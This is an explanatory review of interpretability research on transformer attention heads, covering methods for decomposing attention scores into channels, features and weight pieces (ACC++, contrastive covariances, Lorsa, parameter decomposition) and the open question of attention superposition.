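Luger and colleagues would like to break an attention layer into units with one behaviour each, as transcoders do for feed-forward layers. They describe four obstacles:

- Researchers have worked out too few heads in detail to know what such units look like.
- Many heads are polysemantic, and there is no automatic way to divide them.
- Attention superposition may spread one behaviour over several heads.
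- Some units may need so many dimensions that they would be hard to interpret even in isolation.

In May 2026, the group knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has since reported units that usually span several heads.

The public version of HeadVis makes it easier to collect examples. It covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). Anyone running the tool on another model can start from Anthropic's code release, but must supply the parts that process new prompts and, for attributions, a trained dictionary of features. The researchers traced the Zambian feature back to "chikumbuso" with a function that ranks heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, but the code release doesn't include it.

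Heads that often attend over long distances remain little studied. Luger and colleagues would like to know how the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts at the start of a conversation, continues to guide a model through a long exchange. Researchers have mostly applied the existing methods to short texts. Friedman and colleagues trained their SAEs on sequences of 64 tokens, and Liu and Deng's tests of key hubs typically covered 50 to 80 later tokens, whereas a system prompt may be thousands of tokens away from the answer it affects.

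An instruction in the system prompt may also influence the answer indirectly. One head could copy part of the instruction to a nearby token, and a later head could copy it from there to the answer, just as the Zambian feature reached "Ivory" through "a". Measuring only the attention from the answer to the system prompt would miss that route.

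## The recipient's name in a sentence: finding the signal that two tokens share

QK attribution relies on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but researchers can also look for what a query and a key have in common without an SAE, using a head's weights or its queries and keys. They have developed the weight-based methods mainly on one small task, in which a model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. On this task, a head that attends to the right name usually relies on only a few of the directions available to it, though it is harder to say what those directions represent.

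### How GPT-2 picks Mary

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The model has to choose the indirect object, Mary, over the subject, John. Researchers measure how well it does this by subtracting its output score for "John" from its output score for "Mary".

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a set of components in GPT-2 small, called a circuit, that carry out this task together. At the second "John", some heads in the early and middle layers detect that the name has occurred before. Later heads copy this information to the last token, "to". There it changes the queries of a third group, the name mover heads, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name mover heads then copy the attended name into the output.

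The circuit showed which heads take part, but not exactly what information makes the last group choose Mary. Wang and colleagues found that this information included a signal about the position of the first "John", but they could not tell how the model represented that position.

Kissane and colleagues found an answer in 2024 with SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. When they removed features one at a time at the second "John", three features in layer 5 stood out. One mattered when the repeated name had first appeared after "and", as in the sentence above. The other two mattered when it had first appeared before "and", as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

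They then tested this without the SAEs. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of two attention layers with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra filler text, but kept the repeated name and the word "and" in the same order. About 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right name remained, compared with deleting the outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43 per cent remained. So the signal depends much more on the word "and" than on how far apart the names are.

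The SAEs could not cover the whole circuit because the model performed noticeably worse when their reconstructions replaced the attention outputs of the first layer and some later layers.

### Splitting a score into channels

A head's weights offer another way to divide up a score. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 entries, but each query and key has only 64. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, uses this to split the product of the query and key matrices into 64 channels. If x is the residual stream at the query position and y is the stream at the key position, the score is

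s = Σₖ (x · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · y)

where uₖ is the direction that channel k reads on the query side, vₖ is the direction it reads on the key side, and σₖ is its strength. (The strengths here include the division by √d, and the formula leaves out biases and rotary encoding.) A channel raises the score if its two readings have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. Each query-side direction is paired with just one key-side direction, so there are only 64 terms to examine, compared with the thousands there can be in QK attribution.

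The table shows an invented head with two channels, attending from "to".

| Channel | Reading at "to" | Strength | Reading at "Mary" | Reading at "John" | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 |

"Mary" scores 5 and "John" scores 1, so if these were the only two tokens, "Mary" would get 98 per cent of the weight. Channel 1 supplies most of the score for "Mary", but it adds the same amount to the score for "John", so removing it would leave the weights unchanged. Without channel 2, each name would get half the weight.

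In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) applied this decomposition to GPT-2 small with 256 sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each score, they set aside the largest group of channels whose contributions added up to zero or less, and treated the rest as the signal. The signal usually had 20 channels or fewer, and often just 2 or 3. The channels in the signal varied with the input, so studying the weights alone would not have identified them.

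This rule can make a score look simpler than it is. If four channels contribute 4, 3, 2 and −2, the last two cancel and only the first two count as signal, although the third contributes half as much as the first. Franco and Crovella also limited the analysis to cases where a head put more than half its weight on one token and left out attention to the first token of the prompt.

### What would have prevented the attention

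Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, made the search for a signal more precise. When a head attends from one token to another, they use a method called attention-causal communication (ACC) to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had written nothing in those directions. The components are the token vectors, attention heads and feed-forward layers that added to the residual stream before the head read it.

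There are infinitely many sets of directions to choose from, so ACC considers only the directions of the head's own channels. The other difficulty is that softmax weights do not divide neatly among channels. Franco and Crovella therefore replace the weight with relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the others:

rⱼ = sⱼ − (1 / (m − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ sᵢ

Here m is the number of tokens the head can attend to. In the invented example, the relative attention on "Mary" is 5 − 1 = 4, and all of it comes from channel 2. Relative attention is a sum of scores, so it divides exactly among the channels and then among the components that wrote to them. ACC keeps the fewest channels that account for the total, and then the fewest components.

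If a token gets more than an equal share of the weight, its relative attention is positive. But relative attention can also be positive for a token that gets very little weight. If three tokens score 5, 7 and 0, the first has a relative attention of 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, but only 12 per cent of the weight. The average counts the other tokens' scores equally, so a component that lowers the lowest of those scores raises relative attention as much as one that lowers the highest by the same amount.

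ACC needs only one run of the model on one prompt. Most earlier methods for finding circuits rely on patching, in which researchers swap internal quantities between runs on different prompts, often thousands of times. Franco and Crovella found that the signals took up few directions and that changing them affected the model's performance on the task. They also found what they call control signals, which help produce attention sinks. On the indirect-object task, these signals were on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B. Some of the channels that carry them are nearly identical in many heads, which suggests the heads share a way of directing attention to the sink.

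### When channels should match features

There is no obvious reason why a channel should correspond to anything meaningful. The matrix factorisation that produces the channels makes their directions on each side perpendicular to one another, but if a model has more features than dimensions, its features can't all be perpendicular.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a toy model where they could observe the features directly. The model learned to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the researchers trained one attention head to attend whenever the query contained feature A and the key contained feature B. After training, the head had one strong channel, which read feature A on the query side and feature B on the key side.

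The head has to give a high score when both features are present and a low score otherwise. Training therefore turns the channel's directions towards A and B and away from the other features. Franco and colleagues prove that the channel's directions match A and B exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the channel's directions are versions of A and B corrected for their overlap with other features.

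Matching several pairs at once requires the features to be nearly perpendicular. Training the toy model also made them so, because overlapping features are harder to reconstruct. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, each pair got its own channel. The match was weaker when the features were spread unevenly, but the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 even when they were almost as uneven as the researchers estimated for GPT-2. When a head had more pairs to detect than it had dimensions, some features had to share channels.

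The toy head's training target specified which pairs of features should attract attention. A language model has no such target, so its heads might use their channels differently. Franco and colleagues can't observe a language model's features directly, so they tested whether a few channels account for nearly all of the relative attention, as they should if channels match features and only a few relevant features are present.

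The researchers checked this at successive stages of Pythia-160M's training, using heads from its indirect-object circuit. Early in training, the contributions were spread over many channels. By the end, one to four channels typically accounted for the relative attention, although some heads needed more. The largest contributions often came from channels with low strength, so a few dominant channels in the weights can't explain the result. When they rotated the channels' directions at random but kept the strengths the same, the pattern disappeared.

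This is good evidence that the channels are a useful way to divide up a score. It doesn't identify any particular feature, and a channel could carry a mixture of features that usually occur together.

### Smaller circuits with ACC++

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduced ACC++, a successor to ACC with two main changes. One is that ACC++ considers every combination of one component and one channel separately, whereas ACC chose the channels first and then the components. For a head in GPT-2 small with nine layers before it, ACC++ considers about 7,500 candidates.

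The other change is that ACC++ uses the real attention weight instead of relative attention. Suppose a candidate adds cⱼ to the score of each token j, and the head attends to token a. The candidate's credit is

credit = ∫₀¹ pₐ(t) · (cₐ − Σⱼ pⱼ(t) cⱼ) dt

where pⱼ(t) is the weight token j would have if every score were multiplied by t. As t goes from 0 to 1, attention shifts from an equal share for every token to the real pattern. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the attended token with the average of what it adds to all tokens, where tokens with more attention count for more. Channel 1 in the invented example adds 3 to both names, so it gets 3 − 3 = 0. Lowering the score of the strongest rival now earns more credit than lowering that of a hopeless one.

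ACC++ removes the candidate with the most credit, recalculates the weight, and repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold. On the main indirect-object test, the threshold was 2.5 times an equal share, or 12.5 per cent for 20 tokens. ACC++ runs this process once for the query and once for the keys. To build a circuit, it starts with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer, finds what caused each of their attention weights, and continues backwards through the model. Removing candidates in order of credit is fast, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

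Franco and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks: identifying the indirect object, choosing a number greater than an earlier one, and choosing the right gendered pronoun. The table shows the average circuit size for the indirect-object task. A head can appear in a circuit more than once because it may attend between several pairs of tokens.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
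|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller circuits agreed with previously published circuits about as well as the larger ones did. Most of their signals used a single channel. Removing these signals often changed the model's performance on the task, while removing random signals had a much weaker effect. The edits were small, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the residual stream before and after.

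ACC++ also works with rotary position encoding, which complicates QK attribution. It first applies the rotation to the vectors at each position, so each head needs only one set of channels.

### Putting names to the channels

A list of channels doesn't explain a signal in terms a person can understand, so Franco and colleagues collected the token pairs in ordinary text where each signal was strongest. They asked one language model to describe what the pairs had in common, and another to judge whether the description fitted those pairs better than random ones.

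The description passed this test for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. In GPT-2 small, the judge's median accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.76 in an earlier study of SAE features. The test is lenient, because a vague description can pass if it fits the strongest examples more often than random text. Even so, most signals in Gemma-2 2B have no reliable description, and although it is the largest of the three models, it is small compared with current ones. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

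The descriptions are most useful when they help explain why circuits differ. ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so Franco and colleagues could compare the circuits for 15 sentence templates, each with the names in both orders. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more, smaller groups that depended on the template's wording. Two models can therefore perform the same task but be sensitive to different changes in the prompt.

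In GPT-2, one name mover head (head 9 in layer 9) received clearly different signals at "to" depending on the order of the names. In one prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 6 in layer 8 wrote the same signal at "to", and the name mover head attended to "Kelly" because the two signals matched.

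When the indirect object came first, this cue would have pointed to the wrong name. The head instead relied on signals with vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

The first result fits the 2024 work on SAEs by Kissane and colleagues, who studied the same two heads and found that, with the names in this order, the score for the name after "and" went up. The second of two names joined by "and" is also the second item in a pair, so two quite different methods appear to have found the same signal. The agreement is weaker for the other order. Kissane and colleagues found a specific signal that reduced attention to the name after "and", but the ACC++ descriptions are too general to confirm it.

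Franco and colleagues also compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits again grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Many components were the same across languages, but some signals between them were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits: differences between circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with differences in syntax and 0.88 with differences in ancestry. These figures are uncertain because four languages give only six pairs to compare.

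ACC++ can trace the signal that attracted a head's attention back to a feed-forward layer, but not to what caused the layer to write it. If a feed-forward layer detected that "Kelly" was the second of two names, the circuit would not show how.

### Starting from a known difference

Lee and colleagues begin with the meaning and then look for the directions. Their method, contrastive covariances, requires a researcher to name a feature in advance, such as whether a word belongs to the category the prompt asks about. For many queries q, they collect a key k⁺ that matches the query on this feature and a key k⁻ that does not, and keep everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

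ΔC = average of q k⁺ᵀ − average of q k⁻ᵀ

Each product is a table of every query entry multiplied by every key entry. Anything unrelated to the chosen feature should be the same in both averages, so it should cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

For an invented example, suppose queries and keys have two entries, and only the first represents the feature. The query (1, 1) has the matching key (1, 1) and the non-matching key (−1, 1). The query (−1, 1) has the same two keys with their roles exchanged. Averaged over both queries, the difference is

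| | Key entry 1 | Key entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query entry 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Query entry 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the interaction between the two first entries remains. Real features are rarely confined to single entries, so Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to ΔC. The decomposition gives the directions that represent the feature in the queries, the corresponding directions in the keys, and an estimate of how many dimensions the feature occupies.

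They first tested this on a single attention head trained to find one item among 16. Each item had two hidden properties, and the query specified the values of both. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties together, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. Swapping the recovered parts of two keys moved all the attention from the right item to the item it was swapped with, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less attention. When the head had too few dimensions, it compressed the properties into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the correct number of dimensions.

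### Categories and boxes

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. They started with heads that pick out members of a category from a list, such as the fruits in a list that also contains animals and vehicles. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping the keys' components in this five-dimensional subspace shifted much, but not all, of the attention from a word in the requested category to one outside it, so the heads must also have used something the method had not captured.

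The other test was about binding, or how a model keeps track of what belongs with what. A prompt might contain the statements that the hat is in box O and the jam is in box Z, seven more pairs of objects and boxes, and then a question about which box the jam is in. Earlier work had found two ways for a model to answer. It can use order, because the jam is the second object and Z is the second box, or it can use the object's identity, because Z is the box mentioned with the jam.

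Lee and colleagues isolated order by comparing the box whose place in the list matched the requested object's with the other boxes. They isolated identity by comparing the requested object's box with the box of a different object, requested in a second version of the prompt. They analysed nine heads in Llama that attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

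To see how much each contributed to a score, Lee and colleagues split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. The score splits the same way:

score = order + identity + remainder

In their example sentence, identity contributed more to the score than order, though this may be partly because its subspace has more dimensions. The two together left part of the score unexplained. The breakdown also showed that order favoured one wrong box and identity favoured another, mistakes that softmax could hide. One sentence can't establish how much of a score the two parts usually explain. If the subspaces overlap, the split also depends on which part is calculated first, because the overlap counts towards that part.

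### Searching with and without a question in mind

With contrastive covariances, researchers can only find a feature they thought to look for, but they know which difference the directions were chosen to capture. ACC++ can run on any prompt without a feature chosen in advance, but someone then has to interpret the channels, and the automatic descriptions failed for most of the channels in Gemma-2 2B.

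A named contrast can still be misleading. If every fruit in the prompts is also the shortest word in its list, the method can't distinguish a head that responds to fruit from one that responds to length. Even with well-chosen prompts, the model may divide a concept differently from a person. In the toy test, the head split each hidden property into smaller independent parts, although the researchers had defined it as one feature.

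The two methods also differ in which directions they can find. A head's channels are the same for every prompt, so a feature that does not line up with them is spread over several. The directions from a contrast can point anywhere in the head's query and key spaces, but they depend on the prompts used to calculate them.

Researchers could use one method to check the other on the indirect-object task. They could compare the keys of names before and after "and" in head 9 of layer 9, and see whether the resulting direction matches the channel that carries the "second item in a parallel pair" signal. If it did, swapping that part of the keys for "Jack" and "Kelly" should move the head's attention to "Jack", even though the rest of each name's key would stay the same.

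## Splitting attention heads into simpler units

Researchers usually explain attention one head at a time, but the head may be the wrong unit. One head can have several unrelated behaviours, and a model may also spread one behaviour over several heads, called attention superposition. Several groups have therefore tried to divide attention layers into simpler units with one behaviour each. Two of their methods take the model's attention weights as given, so they can show what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. The others try to explain the weights, but they have either worked only in a small model or left the matching of queries and keys about as complicated as before.

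### A behaviour that no single head shows

Neural networks can store more features than they have dimensions, and an attention layer might similarly hold more attention behaviours than it has heads. In an invented example, two heads attend from the current token to earlier words. Head 1 attends to "Dr" and "Berlin", and head 2 attends to "Dr" and "Paris". Each head writes its own fixed vector whenever it attends to either of its words. The first entry makes a name more likely. The second favours German words if it is positive and French words if it is negative.

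| Earlier token | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr" | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| "Berlin" | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| "Paris" | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

After "Dr", the model predicts a name without favouring German or French, but neither head shows this behaviour alone. Head 1 seems to predict something German after "Dr", which makes sense only when we add head 2's output. The two heads have three behaviours between them, and no explanation of a single head's attention score would reveal the behaviour for "Dr".

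Anthropic researchers built a toy model of this kind in 2024. According to He and colleagues, it fitted five behaviours into two heads.

### How strong the evidence is

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues tested for superposition in a real language model. They trained one set of features that could each draw on any mixture of a layer's heads, and a second set in which each feature had to use a single head. To reach the same error, the single-head set usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret, because they more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

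The team found a similar effect across layers. When they trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the value vectors of two layers together, it needed about half as many active features as separate SAEs for each layer to reach the same error. This made them more confident that superposition exists across both heads and layers.

A year later, Luger and colleagues, from the same laboratory, wrote that they suspected superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements are compatible because the 2025 comparison measures how compactly features can describe a layer. If three heads do nearly the same thing, one feature that can use all three is enough to describe them, but three features are needed if each is limited to a single head. The gap would then appear even if each head were easy to understand on its own.

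Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. Haiku's line-breaking heads carry out a complex behaviour together, but they do not count because each head can be understood on its own. Another convincing case would be a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

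For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues trained a set of simpler attention units and counted how many original heads it took to account for 90 per cent of each unit's output. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. They write in the main text that only about 25 per cent of the units are spread over several heads, but these figures imply about half. The result depends on how their method divides up the layer.

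### Features that take the weights as given

The simplest way to split an attention layer is to train an SAE on its output. The layer's output is a sum over heads and earlier positions, so the input to an SAE feature at position i can be split the same way. Leaving out biases, it is

inputᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ aᵢⱼʰ (w · OₕVₕxⱼ)

where aᵢⱼʰ is the attention weight of head h on position j, OₕVₕ is the head's OV circuit, xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and w is the direction the feature responds to. If one position supplies 4 of a total input of 5, then most of what activated the feature came from there.

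Jermyn and colleagues found these features broadly interpretable. Some represented induction, and others the next item in a series. When they added the features to attribution graphs, the graphs showed the layer and position of each attention step. This helped less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. Each head's contribution to an attention-output feature also changes with the prompt, so the feature has no fixed set of heads.

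Multi-token transcoders, the team's other main tool, describe both ends of the movement. An encoder first computes a feature's activation eⱼ at each earlier position. The feature then moves these activations to the current position with its own mixture of the original heads' attention weights, and a decoder writes the result there. The activation that arrives at position i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ cₕ aᵢⱼʰ) eⱼ

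where cₕ is the feature's loading on head h, which training sets and which then stays the same for every prompt. For example, suppose a feature has a loading of 0.5 on each of two heads, and their attention weights on "Curie" are 0.9 and 0.3. The mixed weight is 0.6, so an activation of 5 at "Curie" arrives as 3.

The researchers trained 100,000 features on a layer of an 18-layer model. One feature tracked negative statements that were about to be reversed. Its output was positive up to the reversal and negative after it. Several features added the activation at the current token and subtracted the activation at the previous token. The researchers were not sure why, but suggested that such features might detect changes between neighbouring tokens, much as an edge detector finds boundaries in an image. Features with similar loadings often had related roles, such as induction or predicting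 punctuation.

Both formulas use attention weights aᵢⱼʰ copied from the original model, so neither tool can explain why the model attends to some tokens more than others. To explain the weights, a method has to compute them from the residual stream.

### Units with their own queries and keys

Jermyn and colleagues had started with a method that does compute them. They trained a much wider attention layer, with many simple heads, to imitate a layer of the original model. To keep each new head simple, they considered a penalty of the form

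penalty = (‖QK‖ · ‖OV‖)^β, with ½ < β < 1

where the two norms measure the total strength of all the directions that the head's QK and OV circuits use. The exponent determines which behaviours training should separate.

Suppose β is 0.75 and every direction has strength 1. Four unrelated rules, each with one direction for matching and one for copying, have a total penalty of 4 if each has its own head. A single head containing all four has a penalty of (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8, so the penalty favours splitting them. An induction head that uses four directions for matching and four for copying also has a penalty of 8. Splitting it into one head for each pairing of a matching direction with a copying direction would raise the total to 16, so the penalty favours keeping it whole.

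Some of the new heads represented single rules or induction, but the results were messy. The researchers could not solve the training problems and turned to simpler experiments.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) also trains a replacement layer with its own QK circuits. Each Lorsa unit reads one direction at the attended token and writes one direction at the current token. Only the most active units contribute to the output at each token. The table shows the setup that He and colleagues used for each layer.

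| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |

One unit in Pythia performed induction only for the word "you". Its QK circuit matched a word that often comes before "you", such as "thank", with an earlier "you" that had followed the same word. Two original induction heads contributed almost equally to this unit.

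Other units in Llama handled sums. For "36+62=", three units picked out the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8; only 36 fits all three.

He et al. also had a language model write explanations of the Pythia units and then predict their behaviour from those explanations. In 24 comparisons with attention-output SAEs, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

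Researchers can use Lorsa to explain the attention weights of its own units. However, it mainly simplifies what heads copy, and its QK circuits are hardly simpler than the original ones. He et al. would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys, but performance fell sharply when they had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when there were fewer separate QK circuits than original heads. A group of units that share a QK circuit is therefore much like an ordinary head that uses only a few of its output directions at a time.

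The learned circuits may also differ from the model's own, because Lorsa is trained to match the layer's output, not its attention patterns. When He and colleagues fixed the QK circuits to copies of the original ones, the share of the output that Lorsa left unexplained rose from 11.3 to 12.4 per cent. They take this as evidence that Lorsa learns something the original circuits do not contain. It is also a reason to check any explanation of a unit's score against the original heads.

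### QK diagonalization and the thousand induction features

QK diagonalization, the method in which Jermyn and colleagues paired each query feature with a single key feature, tries to reproduce the attention pattern itself. It predicts the score as

ŝᵢⱼ = Σ_f q_f(i) · k_f(j)

Here q_f and k_f are the activations of the two features in pair f. In the simplest version, called rank-1, each is a single number. Softmax turns the predicted scores into predicted weights. Training penalises both the distance between the predicted and real weights and the activity of the features.

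An ordinary head computes its score as a sum of products, one for each entry in the query and key. If a head has 64 entries, an explanation with 64 active features is no shorter than the original calculation. The team therefore looked for a setup with far fewer active features than entries and a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, but could not find one.

Adding features to an SAE usually reduces its error, but here it made no difference, because about a thousand induction features provided nearly all of the reduction. The other features were almost never active when the SAE was trained on one head at a time. When it was trained on all of a layer's heads together, they were active, but half raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out. This was puzzling because the penalty on activity should have discouraged features with no net effect.

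Induction may simply suit this format, because a query feature such as "Marie" pairs naturally with the key feature "the previous token was Marie". Other behaviours may need one query feature to match many key features, or several matches at once, as Haiku did with "Aunt Mary Sue". QK attribution can show such combinations, but it produces a much longer list of contributions.

Lorsa performed worse with smaller queries and keys, which supports Jermyn and colleagues' suspicion that rank-1 pairs are too limited. But they could not rule out a problem with training, and Lorsa was trained on a different task. Neither result shows how many dimensions a particular behaviour needs.

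### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weight matrices instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, applies it to a whole language model, though a small one with 67 million parameters and four layers. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

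W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece is a rank-1 matrix, which reads one direction v_c from its input and writes one direction u_c to its output. There can be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns. The pieces plus a small correction term sum exactly to the original matrix.

Such a sum can be written in infinitely many ways, so the training is designed to find pieces that the model uses only occasionally. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token. Removing the pieces it marks as unimportant, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the model's output much.

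The last condition matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If piece A adds 5 to some quantity and piece B subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only A lowers the quantity by 5. A test that removed every supposedly unimportant piece at once could miss both. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers try random ones and also use an optimiser to search for those that do the most damage, which is the adversarial part of the method.

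In the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with a probability of 0.586. To show what the adversarial search adds, the researchers looked for a small set of pieces that would preserve this prediction, once with the search and once without it. They then tested each set alone and with the other pieces partly or fully switched on in the most damaging combination they could find.

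| Pieces selected | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | With the most damaging combination of others |
|---|---|---|
| 6, without adversarial search | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, with adversarial search | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces give a simple but incomplete explanation. Some carry information about the princess's gender to the next token, and others detect that "lost" is likely to come before a pronoun. The explanation leaves out the pieces that suppress competing predictions, and we would not notice the omission if we checked only whether it reproduced the answer.

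The method found about 10,000 pieces in use across the whole model, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. With only the important pieces switched on, the model did as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. With all the pieces switched on, it did as well as the original had after 82 per cent. The 8 to 12 per cent result is similar to the figure for the GPT-4 SAE, although that experiment replaced a single layer of a far larger model.

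The pieces also failed under longer adversarial searches. KL divergence, a measure of the gap between the altered and original predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers do not think a decomposition should survive every attack, because an optimiser can exploit random interference from unused pieces, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

### Looking back one token with several heads

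Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention score. For a head h, leaving out scaling and position encoding, the score is

score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (x · v_c) (u_cʰ · u_c′ʰ) (v_c′ · y)

where x and y are the inputs at the query and key positions, c runs over the query pieces, and c′ runs over the key pieces. The outer brackets measure how strongly the two tokens activate each piece. The middle bracket measures how well the pieces match in this head. In the model's second attention layer, the method found 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, so a score is a sum of 720 products.

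Each piece has one reading direction for the whole layer, but the vector it writes has a separate section for each head, so a single query piece can change the queries of all six heads at once. Most query and key pieces had non-zero weights in every head, but this is only weak evidence that they are useful in all of them.

For stronger evidence, the researchers studied how this layer attends to recent tokens. One head puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and several others also favour recent tokens. In several of these heads, the largest query piece and the largest key piece match strongly at short distances but weakly or negatively at longer ones. The match depends on distance because the model uses rotary position encoding. When the researchers removed the largest query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, but removing any other query piece had little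 effect. Subtracting only what the largest query and key pieces together contribute to the scores removed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had it.

One pair of pieces accounts for a behaviour that earlier methods would have found separately in each head. The heads also seem to read from mostly different parts of the residual stream, and together they might carry more information than one head could. The researchers consider the evidence for this weak.

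The result doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard for attention superposition, because the strongest head's attention pattern clearly shows that it attends to the previous token. One of the two pieces is also important at 97 per cent of tokens and the other at nearly 100 per cent, so they mainly explain a preference for recent positions and reveal little about how content attracts attention.

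A second query piece depends much more on content. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matches a key piece that responds to "it". The query piece responds to "is" in both "she is" and "it is", but it usually matters only in "it is", where there is a matching key. The match is rather crude, since a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This behaviour is mostly in one head, with a small contribution from another. In these examples, the behaviour that spans the most heads depends the least on the content of the tokens.

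Pieces in different layers can also work together. After "< u , v", the model has to close the angle bracket. The second attention layer brings information about the opening bracket to "v", and in the third layer this information helps activate a query piece that directs attention to opening brackets. This suggests that one attention step can partly determine where the next one attends. The Goodfire team inferred the sequence from an attribution graph, which measures how strongly one piece influences another but does not show the full calculation between them.

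### What scaling would take

Parameter decomposition had already worked on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) used an earlier version of the method to recover an induction circuit with only one query piece and one key piece in each of two layers. A real language model required many more pieces and a much harder search.

Much of the difficulty comes from judging pieces by the model's final output. Testing each combination of pieces requires running the model, and the adversarial search needs many such runs. The Goodfire team suggests searching more efficiently, improving the network that estimates importance, or decomposing only the parts of a model that matter for a particular kind of text.

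In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) train the pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output, rather than judging the pieces by the model's final output. They learn a set of activation features at the same time. Each feature switches one piece on or off, so each piece is tied to something the model represents at that token.

They compared the two methods by giving a language model four texts on which one piece was active and one text from another piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 0.62 and Goodfire's scored 0.20, the score expected from random guessing. Their method also did clearly better on Qwen-3-8B, which is over a hundred times the size of Goodfire's model.

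Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix in each model for this comparison. In Qwen, it was the attention output matrix, which does not affect where that layer's heads attend. They left out the removal tests because these had mixed or negative effects on their results. The comparison shows that the method can find interpretable pieces in a larger model, but not that the pieces can be removed in any combination. In a separate study of the indirect-object circuit, they recovered pieces for known steps, such as detecting a repeated name. To explain attention in a large model, researchers would still have to decompose the query and key matrices throughout the model and show that the pieces pass the removal tests.

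### Units that may be too complex to describe

Even a perfect way of separating behaviours might produce units that are hard to understand. A head's score can depend on as many independent matches as its query has entries, and Luger and colleagues call a unit with many such matches high-rank. They suspect that sums of units with one-dimensional queries, keys and outputs can't reproduce every real head. If most true units need two to six dimensions, researchers could probably interpret them, since they have interpreted other objects of that size. If some need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head, nobody has a good way to visualise or explain them.

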